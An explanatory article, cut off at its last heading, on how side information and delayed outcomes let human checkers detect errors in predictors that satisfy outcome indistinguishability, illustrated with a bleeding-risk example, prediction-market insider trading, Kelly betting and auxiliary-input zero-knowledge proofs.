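# Side information and delayed ground truth available to human checkers

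## What an indistinguishability guarantee promises a checker

Side information is anything a person knows about a case that is not in a prediction model's input. A doctor who reads a risk score has usually also met the patient. A loan officer looking back at last year's score may now know whether the borrower repaid. Delayed ground truth is side information that consists of the real outcome, or evidence of it, that arrives after the model has produced its output. Checkers, the people who judge a model's outputs, use both all the time.

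What checkers know matters to theory because some mathematical guarantees about predictors and AI systems are in effect limits on what checkers can detect. Under such a guarantee, no test of a certain kind can tell the system's outputs from reality. These tests work from the model's own input, but real checkers often know more than that.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a central example of an indistinguishability guarantee, in response to an old puzzle about what a predicted probability means. Suppose a program gives a patient a 0.3 chance of surviving for five years. If the program used only age and tumour size, 0.3 could mean the share of survivors among patients of the same age and tumour size. If it used a whole genome, no two patients would be alike, so there would be no group to take a share of. The number could instead be an estimate of the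 patient's true chance, p*, but nobody can observe p*. People observe only one outcome per patient, and outcomes cannot even settle whether the true chances are ever anything but 0 and 1. Because the outcomes cannot show whether a prediction matches p*, Dwork and colleagues ask whether anyone could use them to show that it is false.

### Distinguishers and advantage

In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The program takes the contents of a patient's file, x, and predicts the probability p(x) that the patient will live for five years. The outcome o is 1 if the patient did and 0 if not. The board receives historical files in one of two conditions. Either every file contains the patient's real outcome, or every outcome has been generated at random from the program's prediction, so that a patient with a prediction of 0.3 is recorded as surviving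 with probability 0.3. The program passes if the board cannot tell which condition it is in.

A distinguisher formally represents the board. It is a procedure that takes a file with its outcome and either accepts or rejects it. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Hu, Peale and Reingold, 2022) defines a distinguisher's advantage as the absolute difference between the rates at which it accepts real and simulated samples. Accepting a file does not mean approving of it. Because the advantage is an absolute difference, a distinguisher that accepts simulated files more often than real ones distinguishes the program's simulated outcomes from real ones just as well as a distinguisher that does the reverse.

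A predictor p then satisfies outcome indistinguishability, for a class of distinguishers and a tolerance ε, if every distinguisher A in the class obeys

| Pr[A accepts (x, o)] − Pr[A accepts (x, õ)] | ≤ ε

where o is the real outcome and õ is the simulated one, drawn from p(x). The patients come from the same population on both sides of the minus sign. Only the outcomes differ.

Suppose a tenth of the patients are over eighty, 40% of them survive, and the program's predictions for them average 25%. A distinguisher that accepts a file if the patient is over eighty and survived will accept 4% of real files and 2.5% of simulated ones, an advantage of 0.015. The program fails if ε is 0.01 but passes this test if ε is 0.02, even though its predictions for patients over eighty are fifteen percentage points too low on average. Ruling out an error this large in a smaller group requires a smaller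 ε.

The definition covers one file at a time, and a board with a stack of m files can do better, but only to a limited extent. Suppose the real outcomes in the stack are replaced with simulated ones, one file at a time. If the board can tell the all-real stack from the all-simulated stack with advantage ε, at least one of the m replacements must contribute at least ε/m, and a single-file test could exploit that same replacement. So if no single-file test has an advantage above ε/m, no m-file test has an advantage above ε. Dwork and colleagues prove this for boards that can query the program and already have some real files.

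Predictors with this property exist however complicated reality is. One way to build one is to start with any predictor, search the class for a distinguisher whose advantage exceeds ε, use it to correct the predictor, and repeat. Each correction brings the predictions closer to p* by at least some minimum amount, so after finitely many corrections no such distinguisher remains.

### Four levels of access to the program

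The difficulty of the audit depends on how much of the program the board may see. At the lowest level, no-access, the board gets only files and outcomes. At the next, sample-access, each file also includes the prediction p(x). Oracle-access lets the board run the program on any patient, including those outside the sample. With code-access, it can also read the program itself.

The two lower levels correspond to familiar properties. No-access corresponds to multiaccuracy, which requires predictions to be right on average within every group in a given collection. As in the over-eighty test above, each group gives a distinguisher that accepts if the patient belongs to the group and survived. If the smallest group makes up a fraction γ of the population and each of these distinguishers has an advantage of at most αγ, then the average prediction in every group is within α of the group's true survival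 rate. In the other direction, each deterministic distinguisher gives two groups, the patients it would accept if the outcome were good and those it would accept if the outcome were bad. If predictions are right to within ε/2 on average in both groups, the distinguisher's advantage is at most ε.

Sample-access corresponds to multicalibration, which requires that, within every group in the collection, events given probability v happen about a fraction v of the time. An extreme case from the same paper shows how this differs from multiaccuracy. Everyone's true chance of survival is one half, and the program predicts 0 or 1 at random. The predictions average one half over any sizeable, simply described group, so the program is multiaccurate. But a board that can read the predictions will quickly notice that half of the patients who were predicted to survive with certainty have died.

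*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) uses the choice to carry an umbrella to explain how calibration helps a forecast's user. Carrying one on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. Someone who knew the true chance of rain should carry the umbrella whenever that chance is 0.1 or more. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast should follow the same rule, treating the forecast as the true chance. This assumes that the person decides on the forecast alone, so it does not cover someone who can also hear thunder.

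The two upper levels require much larger predictors. For the lower two, a predictor needs to be only about 1/ε² times the size of the distinguishers it has to fool, with size measured in elementary steps of computation. Once the board can make queries, the predictor's size in the known constructions grows exponentially in 1/ε², and with code-access the bound is doubly exponential. Dwork and colleagues give evidence that some such blow-up is unavoidable, assuming that a well-studied problem in graph theory is as hard as it appears. Queries give the board more power because it can choose them after seeing the case. It can check a difficult prediction with little computation by running the program on easier, related patients. Dwork and colleagues therefore conclude that auditors of risk scores should have at least query access and not just a record of past predictions.

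### Why a class of tests stands in for people

Modeling a doctor as a member of a set of procedures limits which tests must fail. Requiring every possible test to fail would be too strong. Hu and colleagues note that if the set contains every possible distinguisher, the largest advantage in it equals the average gap between p(x) and p*(x). Making every test fail is therefore equivalent to learning the true chances, which is often infeasible.

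The true probability can be impossible to compute in practice even when the outcomes involve no chance. Suppose that half of the patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no feasible computation on their files can tell the two groups apart. A program that predicts 0.5 for everyone is wrong about every patient, but no checker with bounded computing power will notice, and no prediction available to such a checker is better than 0.5.

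People have bounded computing power, so it is reasonable to model a human checker as a procedure from a class of bounded procedures. The theorist doesn't have to describe how a doctor, for example, reads a file. The guarantee covers the doctor if whatever she does with the file amounts to some procedure in the class.

A class also lets the designer choose which errors count. Hu and colleagues describe an image classifier for self-driving cars that has to report obstructions on the road. Some error is inevitable with limited data, but missing a parked vehicle is worse than missing a pile of leaves. If the class contains tests for large obstructions, a predictor with an average error of 0.2 and a largest advantage of 0.01 can be preferable to one that has 0.1 for both.

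Outcome indistinguishability does not bring p close to p*. As Dwork and colleagues point out, their constructions also show that one can build an incorrect model whose faults no efficient inspection will find.

### Epistemic efficiency, and markets that insiders beat

A related idea in AI safety doesn't depend on a class of tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, calls an agent epistemically efficient relative to an observer, within some domain, if the observer cannot predict the direction of the agent's errors. His article *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence might not know the exact number, but no human should expect to know in advance that its estimate will be 10% too high, because the superintelligence could follow any reasoning that led the human to that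 conclusion and would already have corrected its estimate.

Both ideas set a standard relative to an observer, and both allow the agent to be wrong as long as the observer cannot exploit the error. The argument for efficiency, though, is about reasoning. A reader's comment under the entry turns it into a short proof. Suppose a human could predict some error that remains in a superintelligence's estimates. A superintelligence is better than humans at predicting such errors, so it would already have found and removed this one. The claim that it is better is plausible if the human's prediction rests on clever reasoning, but it can fail if the human has information the superintelligence lacks, such as what is inside a drawer.

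The entry's main analogy allows for this. It compares an efficient agent to the prices of heavily traded shares, and says one may dismiss out of hand a secret for predicting 10% price changes "using public information". Economists distinguish public from private information more carefully. OpenStax's *Efficient Markets*, a chapter of a finance textbook, sets out three forms of the efficient-market hypothesis, which BSI Economics' *2013 Nobel Prize* traces to a 1970 paper by Eugene Fama. In the weak form, prices reflect all past prices and trading volumes. In the semi-strong form, they reflect all public information, including company accounts and news. The strong form adds private information, and most researchers find it the least realistic of the three because insiders sometimes have an advantage.

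A recent case shows how large that advantage can be. Polymarket is an online market where people trade shares that pay out if an event happens, so the price of a share can serve as a probability. *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, by Mitts and Ofir, reports that six newly created accounts made about $1.2 million between them on the US-Israeli strike on Iran of February 28, 2026, by buying shares for as little as ten cents in the hours before it. One of them placed its first trade 71 minutes before the news broke, when the market price implied a 17% chance of a strike. That price may have been exactly right for somebody who had read every newspaper and nothing else, and a single event could not show that it was wrong.

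The same researchers found more than 210,000 suspicious bets in two years of Polymarket contracts. Columbia Law School's *Professor Joshua Mitts on Prediction Markets and Informed Trading* puts the bets' win rate at nearly 70% and the estimated profit at $143 million. Mitts says only that much of this trading appears to rest on inside information, and that the scope of the problem is open to debate. Still, we would expect this pattern if the price were efficient for the public but not for insiders.

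### What the tests do not receive

Outcome indistinguishability has the same boundary, which the 2020 paper sets out in two footnotes. According to one, distinguishers, like predictors, "have access only to the finite representations of individuals", written x above. The other does not assume the same about Nature, the paper's name for the process that determines the real outcomes. That process may depend on anything about the patient, whether or not it is in the file.

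More data about a person does not necessarily make their outcomes easier to predict. Dwork and colleagues observe that a genome is enough to single out nearly every person on Earth but contains too little information to predict whether that person will repay a loan. They also note that a richer description of the same people may make it possible to tell real outcomes from simulated ones even where no computation on x could, and that a human may be able to get this description easily.

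The four levels of access do not address this problem either. Each higher level shows the board more of the program, but even a board that has read all the code knows nothing about the patient beyond what is in x.

Checkers get their side information, written z, in three main ways. Some know outside facts, as when a nurse has seen the bag of medicines a patient brought to the ward. Some judge after learning the outcome, as when a commuter who got soaked judges the morning's forecast that evening. The medical board also sees outcomes but doesn't know whether they are real, whereas someone who has learned the real outcome elsewhere only needs to compare it with the one they are shown. Checkers also consult other people, as when a homeowner shows a chatbot's repair estimate to a neighbour in the building trade. Cryptographers have long had to account for opponents who have extra information,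 which they call auxiliary input.

A small example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, makes the gap exact. A program predicts whether patients will suffer a serious bleed after an operation, so that o = 1 now stands for a bleed. All the patients have identical files, the same x. One third of them take blood thinners, which the file does not record. Write z = 1 for these patients and z = 0 for the rest, and q(x,z) for the true chance of a bleed given both the file and the medication. For patients on blood thinners q is 0.7, and for the others it is 0.1. The true chance given the file alone is the average of the two:

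p*(x) = ⅓ × 0.7 + ⅔ × 0.1 = 0.3

Out of 300 such patients, about 70 of the 100 on blood thinners and about 20 of the other 200 will bleed, or about 90 in all.

If the program predicts 0.3 for everyone, it does as well as any program can with the same input. Since the files are identical, only the outcome varies between patients, and it is 1 with probability 0.3 whether it is real or simulated. Any distinguisher that uses the file and the outcome therefore has an advantage of exactly zero, regardless of its computing power and even if it also sees the predictions or the code. The program is also perfectly calibrated. But a nurse who has read the medication charts knows that its prediction is far too low for a third of the patients and too high for the rest.

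## How one outside fact defeats the best predictor

The nurse can use what she knows as a test if the audit allows it. Suppose the medical board's exercise also gives the checker the patient's side information z. She still receives a file x with an outcome that is either real or simulated from p(x), and z is genuine in both cases. A real outcome is 1 with probability q(x,z), while a simulated one is 1 with probability p(x) regardless of z, because the program never had z.

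### The largest possible advantage

A few lines of algebra give the best result that any such checker can achieve. Consider the patients with one particular x and z. Let a₁ be the probability that a test accepts them when the outcome on the file is 1, and a₀ the probability that it accepts them when the outcome is 0. The test accepts real cases with probability q·a₁ + (1 − q)·a₀ and simulated cases with probability p·a₁ + (1 − p)·a₀. The difference is

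(q − p) × (a₁ − a₀)

and the test's advantage is the size of this difference after averaging over all patients. Since a₁ and a₀ are probabilities, a₁ − a₀ lies between −1 and 1, so the advantage cannot exceed the average gap between q and p. With E for an average over patients, the limit is

E|q(x,z) − p(x)|

One test reaches it by accepting an outcome of 1 from patients whose risk the program understates and an outcome of 0 from patients whose risk the program overstates, and rejecting everything else. Then a₁ − a₀ always has the same sign as q − p, so no terms cancel in the average.

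The formula also has versions for checkers who know less. If the checker has only x, p*(x) replaces q(x,z), which gives the result of Hu and colleagues from the previous section. Gopalan and Hu prove that for a checker who sees only the prediction and the outcome, the largest advantage is the expected calibration error, the average gap between each prediction and how often the event happened among the cases that received it. The best test for this checker also uses the sign of the gap. A checker who knows more sorts the patients into finer groups, which reveals errors in opposite directions that cancel out in larger groups.

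This happens to the bleeding program, whose prediction of 0.3 averages true risks of 0.7 and 0.1. The nurse's best test accepts patients on blood thinners who bled and patients not on them who did not. Out of 300 real cases, about 70 of the 100 patients on blood thinners and 180 of the other 200 pass, a rate of 0.833. With simulated outcomes, about 30 and 140 pass, a rate of 0.567. Her advantage is the difference, 0.267, which matches the formula's ⅓ × 0.4 + ⅔ × 0.2. Without the medication charts, no test had any advantage.

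An advantage of this size can be detected with few patients. If the nurse checks twenty patients and calls their outcomes real when at least fifteen pass, she will be right about 90% of the time when they are real and about 93% of the time when they are simulated. Even if she works from memory and gets one patient's medication in five wrong, equally often in both groups, her check on each patient still has an advantage of 0.16.

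A checker doesn't have to forecast better than the program to add information. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded factor, an unrecorded factor and some noise. The algorithm makes the best use of the recorded factor. The expert sees both factors but notes only whether each is positive or negative, and adds some noise of her own. For some distributions the algorithm is much more accurate, yet the expert's predictions still contain information that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. The same can happen on a hospital ward. Suppose an anxious nurse puts the risk at 0.9 for patients on blood thinners and 0.6 for everyone else. Her mean squared error is 0.31, against 0.21 for the program, but she still passes the test because her predictions show who takes blood thinners.

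### Changing the prediction does not help enough

The program's designer might try to reduce the nurse's advantage by choosing a different prediction. For any prediction p between 0.1 and 0.7, her largest advantage is (0.5 + p)/3, so lower predictions in that range are better for the designer. The best choice is 0.1, the median risk, because the median of a set of values has the smallest average distance to them. But even at 0.1 the nurse has an advantage of 0.2, because the program understates the risk of patients on blood thinners by 0.6.

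The change also makes the simulated bleeding rate too low. In reality 30% of patients bleed, but in the simulation only 10% now do. A checker who ignores both the file and the medication and accepts every bleed therefore also has an advantage of 0.2. The designer has reduced the nurse's advantage by 0.067, but the program now fails a test that anyone could run. Randomizing the predictions would not help, because a simulated bleed would be exactly as likely as if the program had predicted their average.

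A general limit lies behind this example. Among patients with the same x, the program can give only one prediction, p, and p* is the average of their true risks q. The distance from p to this average is at most the average distance from p to the risks themselves. In symbols, E|p − p*| ≤ E|q − p|. The distance from q to p* is also at most the distance from q to p plus the distance from p to p*. Putting these together gives E|q − p*| ≤ 2·E|q − p|, or

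E|q(x,z) − p(x)| ≥ ½ · E|q(x,z) − p*(x)|

No function of x can reduce the checker's largest advantage below half its value against p*. For the bleeding program, that limit is 0.133, half of 0.267, and the best any function of x can achieve is 0.2.

Other cases come much closer to the limit. Suppose one patient in a hundred has a visible sign that makes a bleed certain, and nobody else bleeds. If a program predicts the correct average of 0.01 for everyone, a checker who sees the sign has an advantage of 0.0198. Predicting zero for everyone cuts this to 0.01, barely more than half, but only by ruling out a bleed even in patients with the sign. So the factor of one half cannot be improved in general, and programs come closest to it when the side information is rare and decisive.

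### The part of the error that training cannot reach

Auditors can also use weights, instead of a rule for accepting and rejecting, to look for errors. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) measures a predictor's failures by the size of E[c(o − p)], where c is a weight between −1 and 1 that may depend on features the predictor lacks. If c is 1 for patients on blood thinners and 0 for everyone else, E[c(o − p)] is the program's average error on those patients multiplied by their share of the population.

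Writing o − p as (p* − p) + (o − p*) splits the error in two:

E[c(o − p)] = E[c(p* − p)] + E[c(o − p*)]

In E[c(p* − p)], the gap between p* and p depends only on x. The weight c therefore matters only through its average among patients with the same x, and a program that learns to predict p* brings this part to zero. The remaining part, E[c(o − p*)], does not contain p, so more data on x, a larger model or longer training cannot change it. Among patients with the same x, it equals the covariance of c and o, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. Over all patients, it is the average of these covariances.

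In the bleeding example, patients who take blood thinners and bleed make up 0.233 of the population. If medication and bleeding were unrelated, this share would be ⅓ × 0.3 = 0.1. The covariance is the difference between the two, 0.133. When the program predicts 0.3, the removable part is 0 and the whole error of 0.133 is covariance. When it predicts 0.1, the removable part is 0.067 and the total error rises to 0.2.

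A program can pass a single test by making an opposite error that cancels the covariance. If it predicts 0.7 for everyone, the removable part becomes −0.133 and the total error on patients who take blood thinners is zero. But the mirror-image test, with a weight of 1 on the patients who do not take them, then gives an error of −0.4. Because all the files are identical, the program must make the same prediction for every patient, and no single prediction can pass both tests.

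The same covariance gives a lower bound on how much a forecaster could gain from the nurse. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) sort cases into groups within which no model in a chosen class has much predictive power. They prove that, within each group, a straight-line fit to an expert's judgments has a lower mean squared error than any model in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance between judgments and outcomes, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. If the nurse answers 1 for patients on blood thinners and 0 for the others, the guaranteed reduction is 0.071. The actual reduction is 0.08, from 0.21 to 0.13.

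### How much information the checker needs

The advantage can also be bounded by the amount of information in z. The relevant quantity is the conditional mutual information I(O;Z|X), which measures how much z tells about the outcome to somebody who already has x. To compute it, one compares the risk q with the average risk p* for each patient, using the relative entropy

kl(q‖p*) = q·ln(q/p*) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p*))

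and averages the result over patients. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. In the example the relative entropy is 0.339 for patients on blood thinners and 0.116 for the others, so I(O;Z|X) is 0.19 nats.

Pinsker's inequality, which appears in this two-outcome form in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), connects relative entropy to ordinary distance: kl(q‖p*) is at least 2(q − p*)². Averaging both sides shows that the mean squared gap between q and p* is at most I(O;Z|X)/2. The square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, and so

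E|q(x,z) − p*(x)| ≤ √( I(O;Z|X) / 2 )

For the bleeding program, the bound is 0.309 and the true advantage is 0.267. If z adds no information beyond x, the bound is zero and the informed checker has no more advantage against p* than any other checker.

Because of the square root in the bound, a little information can give a checker a large advantage. For example, if an event has a true chance of one half given x, a tip that moves this chance to 0.6 or 0.4 equally often contains only 0.02 nats, about 3% of the information needed to know the outcome for certain. A checker who has the tip gets an advantage of 0.1, almost exactly the most the bound permits. To guarantee an advantage of no more than 0.01 using this bound, the designer would have to be sure that checkers hold at most 0.0002 nats per case.

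The bound on the advantage is tighter when outcomes are rare. The same textbook gives a refined version of Pinsker's inequality that is stronger for small probabilities. If no patient's risk is above 1%, even after taking z into account, the refined inequality lowers the bound to a fifth of its former size.

Mutual information is one of many sensible measures of what side information is worth when an outcome has only two possible values. *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (Jiao, Courtade and colleagues, 2014) defines the benefit of side information as the reduction in the smallest loss that a forecaster can expect. The paper also requires that removing details of the outcome unrelated to the side information must not increase the benefit. For outcomes with three or more possible values, the only measure that qualifies is mutual information, up to a choice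 of unit, or conditional mutual information if the forecaster already had other information. For two-valued outcomes, such as a bleed or no bleed, the measures that qualify also include the reduction in squared error and the reduction in wrong yes-or-no guesses.

z can be useless by one of these measures and useful by another. If the risk on blood thinners were 0.45 instead of 0.7, a doctor who had to guess yes or no would guess "no bleed" for every patient, with or without the chart. The chart would prevent no wrong guesses, but the nurse could still use it to tell real outcomes from simulated ones.

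### What a bettor would pay for it

Both the advantage and the mutual information can be interpreted in terms of money. The program's prediction can be treated as the price of a share that pays one dollar if the patient bleeds, as on Polymarket. A matching share pays one dollar if the patient does not bleed. For each patient, a trader who knows z buys one share of whichever kind is underpriced. Her average profit is the average gap between q and p, or 26.7 cents per patient, which equals the largest advantage.

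*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) considers a gambler who reinvests his winnings and has a private wire that reports the results of baseball games while bets are still open at the old odds. If the teams are evenly matched and the wire never errs, he can stake everything each time and double his money with every game. If the wire sometimes errs, staking everything still maximizes his expected wealth, but he will eventually go broke with probability one. Kelly showed that the gambler's money grows fastest in the long run if he divides it among the possible outcomes in proportion to their probabilities given the message. The wire then adds exactly the mutual information between message and result to his growth rate. Kelly noted that the wire could stand for all the inside information an investor has.

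In the ward example, the program sets the odds. The bettor puts 70% of her capital on a bleed when the patient takes blood thinners and 10% when the patient does not, with the rest on no bleed. A bleed in a patient on blood thinners multiplies her capital by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, while a bleed in a patient not taking them cuts it to a third. Over many patients, her capital grows at an average rate of 0.27 doublings per case (the 0.19 nats from before, converted to bits), so it doubles about every three and a half to four patients. Somebody who knew only x could make no money at these odds.

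Lowering the prediction to 0.1 also makes the predictor easier to bet against. Kelly proved that when the bookmaker takes no cut, side information adds the same amount to a gambler's growth rate whether the odds are right or wrong. He also proved that wrong odds can only help the gambler. At a prediction of 0.1, anyone who has noticed that 30% of patients bleed can achieve a growth rate of 0.22 bits per case without knowing anything about medication. The nurse's side information adds 0.27, for a total of 0.50 after rounding. Lowering the prediction therefore reduced her advantage in a single test by a quarter but nearly doubled her growth rate from betting.

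An outside fact z helps only to the extent that it adds information to x. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2009) extends Kelly's result to tips that arrive one race at a time, when gamblers also know the earlier results. One of its examples has two horses and a tip that is sometimes wrong. If the tip is right 90% of the time, the paper's formula gives it a value of 0.53 bits per race when each race is an independent fair coin toss. The value falls to 0.21 bits when the last winner wins again nine times out of ten, because the earlier results already provide much of the information in the tip.

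### Too little computing power or too little information

A program may predict 0.3 for every patient because the medication is missing from the file, or because it is there in a form the program cannot use. Suppose a second hospital stores each patient's medication in x, but with encryption that no feasible computation can break. The best feasible prediction is still 0.3, and the program's squared error is still 0.21. A nurse who has seen the patient's medicines still has an advantage of 0.267.

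p* differs between the two hospitals. At the second one, the file determines the medication, so p*(x) is 0.7 for some patients and 0.1 for others, and I(O;Z|X) is zero. The information bound still holds but is useless there, because it limits the advantage against p*, which nobody can compute, and not the advantage against the program the hospital actually runs. The formula E|q − p| applies to both hospitals because it holds however p was produced.

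Ordinary mutual information measures what z adds for a reader with unlimited computing power. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses several alternatives that depend on the observer's abilities, including time-bounded entropy, which measures how random data look to an observer with limited computing power. Under another, V-entropy, processing data can increase the information in them, which is impossible in the classical theory. Decryption is an intuitive example of why such a measure is useful, because decrypting the file adds a great deal of information for a doctor but none for an unlimited reader.

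More computing power would solve the second hospital's problem but not the first's, where every program that sees only x leaves the nurse with an advantage of at least 0.2. Gollakota and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of extra features. Some are intermediate results that the predictor computed from its own input, which a checker with enough computing power could reproduce. Others come from outside, for example from human experts, and may contain information that no amount of computation on the input would yield.

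Their example is a model that screens X-rays, trained on data from several hospitals. A hospital that uses it may have far less computing power than the developer, but it has the doctor's observations and the patient's history. The model may be multicalibrated with respect to very complex functions of the image and still fail a test based on a simple function of these new features. The nurse's test is simple, since it only compares one yes-or-no fact with another. Yet even the class of all functions of x doesn't include it, because it uses an input that isn't in x.

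In practice, it can be hard to tell why an expert adds to a model's predictions. Alur, Raghavan and Shah note that the expert may have information missing from the data, a way of using the data that lies outside the model class, or both. They also describe a way to separate the two in principle. If people have bounded computing power, one can let the model class contain every function of x that can be computed within those bounds. An expert whose predictions no member of that class can reproduce must then know something that is not in x.

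## Non-uniform distinguishers and auxiliary input in cryptography

Cryptographers also define security by the failure of tests. For example, an encryption scheme is secure if no efficient test can tell the encryption of one message from the encryption of another. Real attackers often know something before they start, so cryptographers had to work out which kinds of prior knowledge their definitions already covered and which needed a new definition.

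### Advice that does not depend on the case

A uniform distinguisher is a single program that handles inputs of every length. A non-uniform distinguisher also gets an advice string for each input length before it sees the sample. The string can contain anything that fits, such as a table of constants, and there need not be a known way to compute it. Goldreich (1993), in *A Uniform-Complexity Treatment of Encryption and Zero-Knowledge*, notes that advice never makes an attacker weaker and may make one stronger. With advice, an attacker can answer some questions that no ordinary program can. If there is only one yes-or-no question for each input length, one bit of advice per length is enough, however hard the questions are.

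Advice of this kind costs little to cover. Suppose a checker holds side information z that is independent of the sample. For each value of z, let Δ(z) be the difference between her acceptance rates on real and simulated samples when she holds that value. Because z is independent of the sample, her overall difference is just the average of Δ(z), and an average is never larger in size than its largest term:

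|E Δ(z)| ≤ max |Δ(z)|

At least one fixed value of z therefore does at least as well as the random one. A programmer can write that value into the test, which then needs no side information. If the class of distinguishers contains the enlarged test, the original guarantee already covers the checker. When the board cannot query the predictor, the predictor has to grow only in proportion to the tests, so a little advice requires only a slightly larger predictor. In cryptography, this argument requires the stronger assumption that the underlying problem is hard even for programs with advice.

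For example, a nurse's drug handbook is the same for every patient, so it gives her no advantage against the bleeding program.

The averaging argument fails for the medication chart because z and the outcome are related. If a programmer fixes z at 1 in the nurse's best test, the test accepts everyone who bled, which is 30% of patients whether the outcomes are real or simulated. With z fixed at 0, it accepts everyone who did not bleed, which is 70% in both conditions. Neither version has any advantage in telling real outcomes from simulated ones.

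Goldreich shows that for encryption one can sometimes fix z even when it depends on the sample. If an eavesdropper already knows part of a message, one can choose the partial knowledge with which she does best and consider only the messages that fit it. Her knowledge is the same for all of those messages, so the test can include it as a constant. This works because the non-uniform definition of secure encryption covers every distribution of messages, including the narrower one. The same argument fails for outcome indistinguishability, which covers only one population of patients. Keeping only the patients on blood thinners creates a new population, with a true risk of 0.7, for which the program had no guarantee.

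### Zero-knowledge proofs and their simulators

Cryptographers worked out how to handle knowledge about the individual case while studying zero-knowledge proofs. *The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan, 2007) describes these as proofs in which a prover convinces a verifier that an assertion is true without revealing anything else.

Goldreich sets out a well-known example. The assertion is that one can colour the points of a certain network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The prover knows such a colouring and wants to keep it secret. She shuffles the three colours at random, puts the colour of each point in its own locked box and sends the verifier all the boxes. He picks one line, she opens the boxes at its two ends, and he checks that the colours differ. (Cryptographic commitments, which hide a value but prevent the sender from changing it later,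 play the part of the boxes.)

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must have a fault. In a network with 100 lines, a cheating prover has at least a 1% chance of being caught each round. After a thousand rounds, her chance of escaping detection is at most about 1 in 23,000.

An honest prover shows the verifier only two different random colours per round, which he could have made up himself. Cryptographers make this idea precise with a simulator, an efficient program that produces fake transcripts of the conversation without the prover's help. For the colouring proof, the simulator guesses which line the verifier will pick, puts two different random colours in the boxes at that line's ends and puts a dummy value in all the others. If the verifier's program picks that line, the simulator keeps the transcript; otherwise it starts again. With 100 lines, this takes about 100 attempts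 on average. The fake transcripts differ from real ones only in the contents of boxes that stay locked, and no efficient test can detect that difference.

Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, introduced the idea and illustrated it with a reporter deciding whether to call a police officer about a crime. If the reporter can type out by himself the same conversations he would have with the officer, he has no reason to call. Their definition requires that for every efficient verifier, including one who cheats, there is an efficient simulator that works from the statement x alone. For every true statement, no efficient distinguisher may be able to tell the simulator's transcripts from real ones. The 1989 journal version, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, describes the distinguisher as a "judge" who receives a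 sample and returns a verdict of 0 or 1, the same job the medical board has in outcome indistinguishability.

### Running a proof twice

The colouring proof is convincing only after many rounds, so it must remain zero-knowledge when repeated. The 1985 definition does not guarantee this, although one would expect it to. Goldreich and Oren (1994), in *Definitions and Properties of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, compare this expectation to adding up zeros and getting zero. Goldreich and Krawczyk (1990), in *On the Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proof Systems*, constructed a protocol that is zero-knowledge when run once but not when run twice in a row. Their proof does not assume that any problem is hard, but it uses a prover with unlimited computing power.

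Judging by the summary in Birrell and Vadhan's *Composition of Zero-Knowledge Proofs with Efficient Provers* (2010), the protocol works rather like a password system. Each input length has a set of strings that no efficient test can distinguish from random ones. No efficient program can find a member of the set, but the prover can. In the first run, the prover gives the verifier a member. A simulator can use a random string instead, and no efficient test can detect the substitution. In the second run, the verifier sends the string back, and the prover recognizes it and reveals a secret that the verifier could not have computed. A simulator of both runs would have to produce that secret from the input x alone.

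So the protocol was safe only against a verifier who started with nothing but x. Anyone who already had the password could have extracted the secret in a single run, and the first run gave the verifier that side information for the second.

### Giving the simulator what the verifier knows

Goldreich and Oren's remedy is to allow for side information from the start. They call a proof auxiliary-input zero-knowledge if, for every efficient verifier V*, there is an efficient simulator M such that, for every true statement x and every string z,

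M(x, z) is indistinguishable from what V* sees when it starts with x and z

Goldwasser and colleagues added the same extra input, a string z, in their 1989 version and credit other researchers with independently seeing the need for it. The string may depend on x in any way, and it may even be one that no efficient program could compute, since the verifier may have got it from an earlier interaction with a very powerful machine.

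The simulator receives z because the definition concerns what the verifier gains from the conversation, which excludes what he already knew. The colouring proof is easy to adapt, since its simulator already runs the verifier's program to find out which line it would pick and now only has to pass z to that program as well. All the zero-knowledge proofs known at the time used simulators that treated the verifier's program as a black box, and Goldreich and Oren prove that every such proof meets the stronger definition. The password protocol does not meet the stronger definition, because z could be a password.

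The new definition also makes it safe to repeat the protocol. After each run, everything the verifier knows, including the transcript, becomes his auxiliary input for the next. The simulators can be chained the same way. The first produces a fake run from x and z, the second takes that run as part of its auxiliary input and produces another fake run, and so on.

To show that the chain is convincing, Goldreich and Oren replace real runs with simulated ones, one at a time, as in the argument about the medical board's stack of files. If a test tells k real runs from k simulated ones with advantage δ, at least one replacement contributes δ/k or more. The runs before the replaced one are real, and the runs after it are simulated. The test's advantage at this step is an average over possible histories of the earlier runs, so some fixed history h gives an advantage of at least δ/k. This history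 can serve as the auxiliary input to the replaced run. The definition covers every auxiliary input z, including h, so no efficient test can have an advantage that large.

This step, which fixes the value that works best, is the same one that put advice into a test. It succeeds here even though h may contain a lot of information about the particular statement, because the simulator also receives h. Under the 1985 definition, the simulator would not have h, and the proof would fail at this step.

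Auxiliary input is still limited because the verifier receives it before the run begins. Goldreich and Krawczyk proved that two simultaneous runs can leak information even under the stronger definition. Birrell and Vadhan give an example with an efficient prover, assuming a suitable key agreement protocol exists. In their proof system, the verifier can claim to know a certain secret, and if he proves it, the prover gives him the key. A cheating verifier opens two conversations. In one, he asks the prover to show that she knows the secret. In the other, he claims to know it and passes on the messages from the first conversation as his own, which convinces the second prover to give him the key. The verifier never learns the secret, and no string he could have held at the outset would capture this attack, because he relays answers to questions as they are asked.

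### Which tests a proof has to pass

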